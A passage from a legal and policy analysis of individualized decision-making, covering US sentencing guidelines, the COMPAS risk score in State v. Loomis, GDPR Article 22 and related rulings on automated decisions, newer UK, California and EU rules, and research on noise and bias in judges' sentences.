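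A month later the Court refused to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case*, reports that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, but the likely outcome contrasts with that of Smith, who will live even though the experts in his case disagreed.

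### The federal guidelines and Booker

Outside capital cases, the US Constitution leaves legislatures much freer to prefer consistency. Federal judges could once choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and similar offenders received very different terms. In 1984 Congress sought consistency by creating the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987 and bound judges in nearly every case.

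The guidelines work like Michigan's admissions worksheet. A judge starts from a base level for the offence, adds or subtracts levels for listed facts, and scores the offender's past sentences to place him in one of six criminal-history categories. A table with 43 offence levels and six categories then gives a sentencing range in months. For example, robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels, brandishing a gun adds 5, and a prompt guilty plea usually subtracts 3, which leaves 24. Two earlier prison terms of more than 13 months each put the robber in category III. Part of the table is shown below.

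| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 51–63 months | 63–78 months | 100–125 months |
| 27 | 70–87 months | 87–108 months | 130–162 months |

So he faces 63 to 78 months, whatever sort of person he is. The Commission's policy statements treated an offender's education, work record and family ties as "not ordinarily relevant". A judge could depart from the range only for a circumstance the Commission had not adequately considered.

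The Supreme Court ended the binding guidelines to protect the right to a jury, a reason that had little to do with individual offenders. A Wisconsin jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which gave a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had probably handled another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge imposed 360 months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Court held that this violated the right to a jury, because a judge's findings had increased the maximum penalty that the law allowed. A different five-to-four majority then struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, rather than requiring juries to find the extra facts.

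The guidelines have been advisory ever since. A judge must still calculate the range correctly and consider it, then apply a list of factors that Congress wrote in 1984. The list includes both the "history and characteristics of the defendant" and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between defendants with similar records. Blackmun found these two demands irreconcilable, and Congress ranked neither above the other.

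*Gall v. United States* (2007) showed how far a judge could now depart from the sentencing guidelines. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy for several months as a student, quit, finished his degree and started a business. Prosecutors charged him years later. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and said that a judge may not presume the guideline range to be reasonable and must make "an individualized assessment based on the facts presented".

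Since 1 November 2025 the guidelines have also omitted nearly all the old provisions on departures. Judges now calculate the range and go straight to the statutory factors. The grid is still the starting point and a strong influence on sentences. By some measures, disparities between judges grew after *Booker*.

### Loomis and the risk score

A risk score, much like the guideline range now, is a number that a sentencing judge must not treat as the answer. The leading American decision on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent.

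The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score their risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and risk tools that suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

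Loomis appealed partly on the ground that the score was group data and so denied him an individualized sentence, which Wisconsin's courts have called a cornerstone of the state's criminal law. His expert compared COMPAS to car insurance, where actuaries identify risky groups of drivers. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, acknowledged in its guide for practitioners that risk assessment predicts group behaviour and not what an individual will do. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

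The court accepted all this but still ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that a judge who weighs the score together with other facts has more complete information for reaching an individualized sentence, and that a constitutional problem would arise only if the score were the determinative factor. The court also noted that the corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases, and said it expected judges to use similar discretion. Loomis had objected to the nature of the evidence, and the court responded by limiting the weight judges could give it and trusting them to weigh it properly.

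The court was right on the narrow point, for the reason Schauer gives. A judge who infers from 12 arrests that a man will offend again is generalizing too, so excluding the score would not have kept group data out of the sentence. But the answer works only if the judge has something else to weigh the score against, and in this case he had less than it seemed. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge later said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings from the record. A score computed mostly from the same record may correct a judge who gives arrests too much or too little weight, but it cannot independently confirm his reading of them.

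Loomis also argued that he could not check the score, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how COMPAS weighs each factor. The court replied that he could verify his answers to the questions and argue that other information showed the score was wrong. That would help someone whose file contained an error, but not someone who suspected that the tool gave too much weight to a true answer.

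His third argument concerned sex, which COMPAS takes into account, though the parties disagreed about how. The court accepted the use of sex because men reoffend at a higher rate, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the US Supreme Court had refused to let accuracy justify the same kind of generalization. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, since *Manhart* applied an employment statute and Loomis brought no equal protection claim.

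### Limits, warnings and whether they work

The Wisconsin Supreme Court attached conditions to its approval. Judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat a score as the determinative factor in deciding whether he can safely be supervised in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and also warn the judge that:

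- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and its users must keep monitoring it as populations change;
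- Northpointe developed it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, but if he decides the offender cannot, the offender goes to prison. This is roughly what happened to Loomis. The court upheld his sentence because the judge had given other reasons and said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, a claim that any judge could make and nobody can test.

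Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe even though it "needed all the help it could get", since her colleagues had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers.

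In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argues that the decision failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The warnings are the decision's weakest part. The warning about group data applies to every defendant, so it gives a judge no reason to discount one person's score more than another's. The warning about minority offenders does not indicate the size of the problem. The news organization ProPublica had analyzed 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found black defendants far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher-risk, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who sees a black defendant's score of 8 and reads that questions exist cannot tell whether to lower the score, or by how much.

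The report on Loomis already carried the department's warning that risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The written warning did not prevent this use of the scores, though one case cannot show how judges generally behave. That is a question for the studies of judges who work with risk scores. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2017.

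### Ewert v. Canada

Two years after *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Canada made the agency that used risk scores responsible for checking their accuracy. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had known since 2000 of concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without checking whether they were.

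A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that a risk score counts as information and that the service had broken this duty. Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, lost his constitutional claims, in part because he had not proved that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The court did not forbid the tools, but it declared that the service had to research whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners or stop using them for that group.

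Ewert v. Canada concerned prison administration, and Canadian sentencing judges have a separate duty to consider an Indigenous offender's background. But the decision offers a better remedy for doubtful scores than a warning. Wisconsin's court told judges that COMPAS had not been validated for the state's population and allowed them to keep using it. The Canadian court told the people who chose the tools to find out whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners, which individual judges and prisoners could not do themselves. Even so, a tool may pass every test for Indigenous prisoners as a group and still be wrong about Ewert.

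### New rules in 2025

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble gives the presumption of innocence as the reason and adds that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is close to the right Jorgensen proposes. COMPAS starts from verified past offences, so a tool like it would more likely be classed as high-risk, a category the Act regulates but permits.

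Brazil went further in March 2025, when its National Council of Justice adopted a resolution barring courts from using AI to assess personal characteristics or behaviour in order to predict reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. Judges therefore cannot cite such a risk score in their reasons, but they can still rely on their own estimate of the same risk.

Virginia instead regulated who makes the decision. A 2025 statute requires a judicial officer or another responsible person to make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants may challenge an AI tool's recommendation through ordinary legal objections, but the statute does not specify how much weight a recommendation may carry. The judge who sentenced Loomis would have complied with the statute, since he read the file, heard the lawyers and announced the sentence himself.

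## Data protection: the right to have a human involved

Like Virginia's sentencing statute, European data protection law focuses mainly on whether a person makes the decision. It has applied this approach for decades, and to far more kinds of decision. Its central rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. The rule covers decisions about loans, jobs, welfare benefits and platform work, and it binds both companies and public bodies. A separate EU directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

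### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France adopted the earliest version of this right in its data protection law of 6 January 1978. Courts could not base a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. Anyone who faced the results of an automated system could demand to know its reasoning and contest it. The ban on courts survives in French law, so a French judge could not do what the judge in *State v. Loomis* did and rely on a COMPAS score to rule out probation.

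The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their work performance or creditworthiness. In 1992, the European Commission had justified the rule by warning of what is now called automation bias. It said that the results of increasingly sophisticated software look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate his own responsibility. Yet Article 15 covered only decisions made without a human, and it did not clearly apply to an official who signs whatever the software recommends.

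Courts read the rule narrowly. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score was not an automated decision if it merely gave a human a basis for deciding. The court also let the agency keep the weights in its formula secret.

The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018. Article 22 contains the same rule, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking it.

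### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. As Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of software that turns down an online loan application by itself and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually has too small an effect to count.

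If the coffeehouse chain had turned down the job applicant in Madrid instead of Mexico, Article 22 would have applied. The chain made a decision about her by applying a cut-off, with no person involved, and she lost the chance of a job.

The national data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in guidelines of 2017, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in 2023. The prohibition applies even if nobody objects. The wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, could also be read to let an organization go ahead until someone objects. That reading would give little protection to someone like the job applicant, who may not know that a model scored her.

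The prohibition has three exceptions. An organization may let a machine decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards;
- the person explicitly consents.

An organization that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

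An employer would find it hard to rely on consent, since an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse freely. The contract exception is more promising. Under the authorities' guidelines, a machine-only decision is unnecessary if the organization has an effective and less intrusive alternative, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to shorten the list. The guidelines leave unclear whether this also applies to an employer with 2,404 applications, the average per position that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

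Article 22 requires human involvement, but it does not require an organization to learn more about a person before deciding, or limit how much weight it may give a single number. Individualized consideration in the facts sense comes in only after the decision, through the right to express a point of view. The job applicant could use that right to send a recruiter her reference letter, but Article 22 does not specify how seriously he must take it.

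### Meaningful human involvement

The data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in February 2018, require human involvement to be meaningful and not just a token gesture, so that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

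The recruiter who has full authority to override the model but rejects everyone who scores under 0.5 would probably fail this test. The demand to consider all the relevant data also covers part of the facts sense, because the applicant's letter was in her file. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they do not define how long a review must take or how much of a file a reviewer must read.

A regulator also cannot judge a review by how often the reviewer agrees with the model. Suppose a model marks 1,000 applicants for rejection, 50 of whom deserve an interview. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 50 rejections and agree with the model 95 percent of the time. A careless reviewer who overturned 20 rejections at random would agree 98 percent of the time but would catch, on average, only one of the 50 errors. Because the two rates are so close, a regulator has to examine what the reviewers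 knew, how they worked and whether anyone expected them to disagree. Experiments can test whether real reviewers catch such errors.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether employees of the ride-hailing company Uber had played a real part in decisions to remove drivers from its app. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud, and when they sued in Amsterdam, it replied that a team of its employees had made the decisions. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the court of appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023 because it considered the employees' part little more than symbolic.

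Once a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person affected loses the right it gives them to contest the decision. If a recruiter read the applicant's letter, misunderstood it and rejected her, she would have fewer rights under Article 22 than if a machine had rejected her without ever receiving the letter.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The guidelines deal with an organization that both scores people and makes decisions about them. Often, though, one company calculates the score and another acts on it, as in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023.

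A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that heard her complaint reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

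The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would owe the customer an explanation without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, would owe her nothing. The ruling reverses the approach Germany's highest civil court took in 2014.

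*SCHUFA* also changes the kind of protection Article 22 offers. Under the text, protection depends on whether a human took part in the decision, but the Court considered how much the outcome depended on a score. This is close to the sense of individualized consideration that American courts applied in *Gratz* and *Loomis*, which concerns how much weight one factor receives. In *SCHUFA*, the weight lenders gave the score determined whether Article 22 applied to the company that produced it.

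The Court did not define "strongly". A bank might study each application carefully and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score is accurate and poor scorers seldom have anything else in their favour. If a high refusal rate is enough to show strong reliance, SCHUFA's scores count as decisions even when that bank uses them. If the bank's own review also matters, SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers review applications, which it may not know.

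Hiring software raises the same problem. Workday argued in *Mobley* that each employer's recruiters make the decisions. That argument would help a vendor less in the EU, at least where an employer rarely interviews anyone the software ranks low.

### Explaining the score

People can contest a score only if they understand it. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet then resisted explaining the assessment.

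The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in terms the customer can follow. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Northpointe never had to submit its formula to Loomis's judge in this way. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

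Such an explanation would only partly help the job applicant. The chain might tell her that she would have scored above 0.5 if she had agreed that she finds it easy to follow every instruction. She would then know which answer lowered her score and could point to the letter that explains that answer. But no explanation of the model would mention the letter, because the model never used it, so she would have to realize for herself that the model was missing a relevant fact.

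### Individual review of airline passengers

The Court of Justice has gone further where the state searches for suspects. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to national police units, which compare them with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires officers to review every automated match individually, without relying on the machine, before acting on it. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the Court ruled on it in June 2022 in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*.

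The Court upheld the directive but read it strictly, partly because of the error rate. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated search proved, on individual review, to be false matches. The Court therefore required states to give officers clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in such crimes. Officers must record their reviews, and where appropriate the authorities must prefer the result of the human review to the machine's.

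It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria or weights without human control. If nobody can tell why a system picked out a passenger, the officer cannot properly check the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it. France's Constitutional Council had similarly held in 2018 that public authorities may not base decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules.

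This individual review is more demanding than anything in Article 22. The officer must examine the facts about the passenger before any harm occurs, even if the passenger hasn't requested a review. The Court also limited the officers' discretion so that different officers would treat similar passengers alike. Such a system is feasible because the search flags only a small share of travellers. An employer whose model rejects 41.8 percent of applicants, as pymetrics' scores did, would have far more people to review.

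### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22. According to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), software tracked drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. In both cases, drivers stopped earning income from Uber.

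The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the findings that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about how it did so. The Dutch regulator did not say how much of the fine was for each finding.

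The regulator imposed 46 percent of the highest possible fine, which was about €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other breaches of the GDPR. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The regulator did not forbid Uber to rate its drivers or to drop those with poor ratings. Suppose that a driver's ratings fell because he refused to set off until every passenger had fastened a seat belt. An employee who looked only at the average would deactivate him, just as the software did. He would keep his job only if the employee read the passengers' comments or asked him about them. The guidelines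 support that kind of review, since they require a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The finding against Uber did not depend on that requirement, because the regulator found that nobody had reviewed the cases at all.

### The United Kingdom's new default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

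Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the test from the European guidelines into the legislation. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B still prohibits solely automated decisions, with exceptions, mainly when they are significant and use sensitive data. For all other data, an organization no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to make solely automated decisions.

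As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organization to tell people about significant automated decisions concerning them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

A British applicant who knows that a machine rejected her has nearly the same remedy as a Spanish one, since both can send in the reference letter and ask a person to look again. The Spanish applicant can also argue that the employer should never have left the decision to a machine, and a regulator can act on that argument even if no applicant complains, as the Dutch authority could against Uber. British law usually allows an employer to automate the decision, but the employer must tell applicants and review the decision if they ask. The British system depends more on individuals coming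 forward, so Huq's worry that the wrong people will appeal applies more strongly there.

### California's three-part test

California has addressed automated decisions through consumer privacy law. Its privacy agency finished writing the rules in July 2025, and the state approved them that September. From 1 January 2027, larger companies must comply if they use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care.

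They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

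A recruiter who sees the job applicant's score of 0.43 but not her file would probably fail California's requirement to consider other relevant information. California has thus put part of the facts sense of individualized consideration into a binding definition, while the EU has it only in guidelines.

A business that uses covered technology must notify people beforehand and, if they ask, explain how it used the technology in their case. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision and must consider what the person submits.

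An employer does not have to offer applicants the opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The coffeehouse chain's model predicts which applicants will stay. An applicant could argue that staying in a job is different from being able to do it, and the chain would answer that a worker who leaves is no use to it. The rules do not settle the question. If the chain is right, the applicant can find out how the model led to her rejection but cannot insist that a person read her letter.

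| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A–22D | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a machine decide alone? | Only under an exception | Usually, with safeguards | Yes, after notice |
| Where is the test of human involvement? | In regulators' guidelines | In the statute, without detail | In the regulations, in three parts |
| What can the person demand? | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest | The same, plus information about the decision | An opt-out or a human appeal |
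| Can a rejected job applicant insist on a human? | Yes, if the employer relies on contract or consent | Yes | Not if the hiring exemption applies |

Other governments, including Colorado's, have written their own rules on automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission also wants to loosen Article 22, though less than the United Kingdom did. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and technology law. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission presented the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

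The proposal replaced Article 22's "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a statement that such a decision is allowed only in the three excepted cases. It also provided that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The case for the second change is that the contract exception is hard to use without it. A lender could always hire more staff to read loan applications, so if automation counts as unnecessary whenever a human could decide, almost no automated loan decision can qualify. The Commission presented the change as a matter of legal certainty and said the package as a whole was not intended to weaken protection. Technology companies wanted the simplification too. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, which several trade associations signed, urged governments not to water down the package and described the existing rules as overlapping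 and often contradictory.

The objection is that the word "necessary" would then exclude very little. Under the proposal, organizations did have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but this compares automated methods only with each other. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the test is whether any effective and less intrusive method exists, and human review might be one. In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to what it considered a weakening of one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

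The Commission's wording replaces a right with a conditional permission, but the rule is largely the same. Since *SCHUFA*, Article 22 has been a prohibition with three exceptions, and the new wording permits solely automated decisions only in those three cases. A court might still interpret the exceptions more generously if the law said "may" instead of granting a right.

The first compromise draft that member state governments discussed in the Council of the EU dropped the changes to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A milder version of the changes returned in the April 2026 draft. The Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026) on that draft describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions and preserves its character as a right. The preamble would explain that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract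 even if a human could also make it.

The draft negotiating mandate that the Council of the EU circulated on 22 June follows the same approach. It restores the "right not to be subject" and retains the safeguards of human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, but its preamble keeps the Commission's point about contracts. Preambles are not binding by themselves, but the Court of Justice regularly uses them to interpret EU law, so this one could still make it easier for lenders and employers to rely on the contract exception.

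The governments did not adopt that draft. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an account by a Czech trade association, reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Ambassadors agreed a mandate on 21 October, after another attempt failed two weeks earlier. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the late changes that secured agreement concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), which relays the Council's own summary of the mandate, lists changes to the rules on research, sensitive data and cookies but does not mention automated decisions. By October the argument over Article 22 had become a minor part of the dispute.

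Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected to the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, among other things. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Parliament and the governments can negotiate a final text only after that.

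Under the June wording, an employer could rely on the contract exception to let software reject the job applicant even if recruiters were available to read her file. She would keep the right to have a recruiter reconsider the decision. Her chance of an interview would depend on whether she learned that software had rejected her, whether she asked for a review, and how carefully the recruiter read her letter.

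The present Article 22 applies until the EU changes the law. Data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment for 2027, and employers that use scores to screen applicants first may have to show what their recruiters did with those scores.

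## Noise and bias in human judgment

Article 22 relies on a human reviewer to catch what a machine missed. The protection this gives depends on how well people judge individual cases. Researchers have studied this by giving many people the same case, comparing officials who handle similar cases, and testing people's predictions against those of a formula.

### Two kinds of error

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish noise from bias in their book *Noise* (2021). *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a critical review, repeats their example of someone who tries five times to stop a watch at exactly ten seconds without looking at it. The spread of the five results is noise. If the results average 11 seconds, the extra second is bias.

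Take n judgments x₁ to xₙ of a single case, with average x̄, and let t be the right answer. Then

bias = x̄ − t

noise² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − t)² = bias² + noise².

The last step works because each error, xᵢ − t, is the sum of xᵢ − x̄ and x̄ − t. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, and the cross terms for all the judgments add up to zero because deviations from an average do.

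Suppose the right sentence for an offender is four years, and three judges would give him two, four and nine.

| | Sentence | Error | Error squared | Distance from average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 9 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 9.67 | 0 | 8.67 |

The judges have a bias of one year and a noise variance of 8.67, so their total error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 9.67. A rule that always gives six years has a bias of two years and no noise, so its total error is 4. The rule is more biased than the judges but has less than half their error. Squaring makes large mistakes count heavily, and the third judge's sentence, which is five years too long, accounts for most of the judges' total. In plain years, the rule is only slightly better, with an average error of 2 against 2.33.

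Suppose three offenders deserve sentences of two, four and nine years. Giving each the sentence they deserve produces no error, while giving all three five years produces a mean squared error of 8.67, even though five years is neither too harsh nor too lenient on average. Varying sentences to reflect relevant differences between people is individualization, not noise, which is variation in judgments of the same case.

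A rule can therefore treat everyone alike and still be wrong about each person. Over many cases, the total error is the average of each case's squared bias plus its noise variance. If judges are right on average about each of the three offenders, but their sentences for any one offender have a standard deviation of two years, their error is 4, which is lower than the uniform sentence's error. If the standard deviation exceeds 2.94 years, their error is higher. A rule that uses one more fact, and gives three years to the first two offenders and nine to the third, has an error of 0.67.

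Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people and comparing their judgments. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. Nobody knows it for a prison sentence, but researchers can find it out for some predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

*Noise* defines noise as unwanted variation, and the review criticizes this definition for avoiding the question of who decides what is wanted. People disagree about whether a judge who shortens a sentence because the offender cares for her children is correcting an error or making one. But if the offender's sentence depends on which judge she happens to get, that variation is noise on either view.

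### Federal judges and the same 16 cases

In 1974, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent judges in one circuit reports based largely on 20 real cases and asked what sentences they would give. In one case, the harshest sentence was more than 17 years longer than the most lenient.

A national survey followed in 1979, and Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) published the results in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Interviewers asked 264 federal trial judges to sentence the same 16 invented offenders, each described by seven facts. One was a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed others' lead and pleaded guilty. Someone used a weapon and seriously hurt a victim during the robbery, and the robbers took less than $1,000. The judges could choose any mix of prison, supervision and fine, and they stated how long the offender should actually serve.

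The 208 judges in the main analysis gave an average prison term of seven years. Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms into components.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45 percent |
| Differences between judges in general harshness | 21 percent |
| Interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular facts | 34 percent |

Kahneman and his co-authors call differences in judges' general harshness "level noise" and differences in how judges react to particular cases "pattern noise". If the entire last row counts as pattern noise, the published figures imply that sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of about 4.3 years.

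The judges often disagreed about the purpose of the sentence. A majority named the same purpose in only three of the 16 cases. For the young bank robber, 39 percent mainly wanted to deter others, 25 percent to rehabilitate him and 8 percent to keep him off the streets. In cases where the chosen purpose clearly affected the prison term, judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms and those who wanted to rehabilitate him the shortest.

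Clancy and colleagues found that judges combined the facts of a case with little of the nuance that defenders of discretion describe. Most facts had about the same effect on the sentence whatever the other facts were, much as they would on a points table. The judges seemed to be using their own guidelines, which differed from judge to judge. In a smaller group of 116 judges, political outlook, region and views on punishment explained about 40 percent of the variation in average prison terms.

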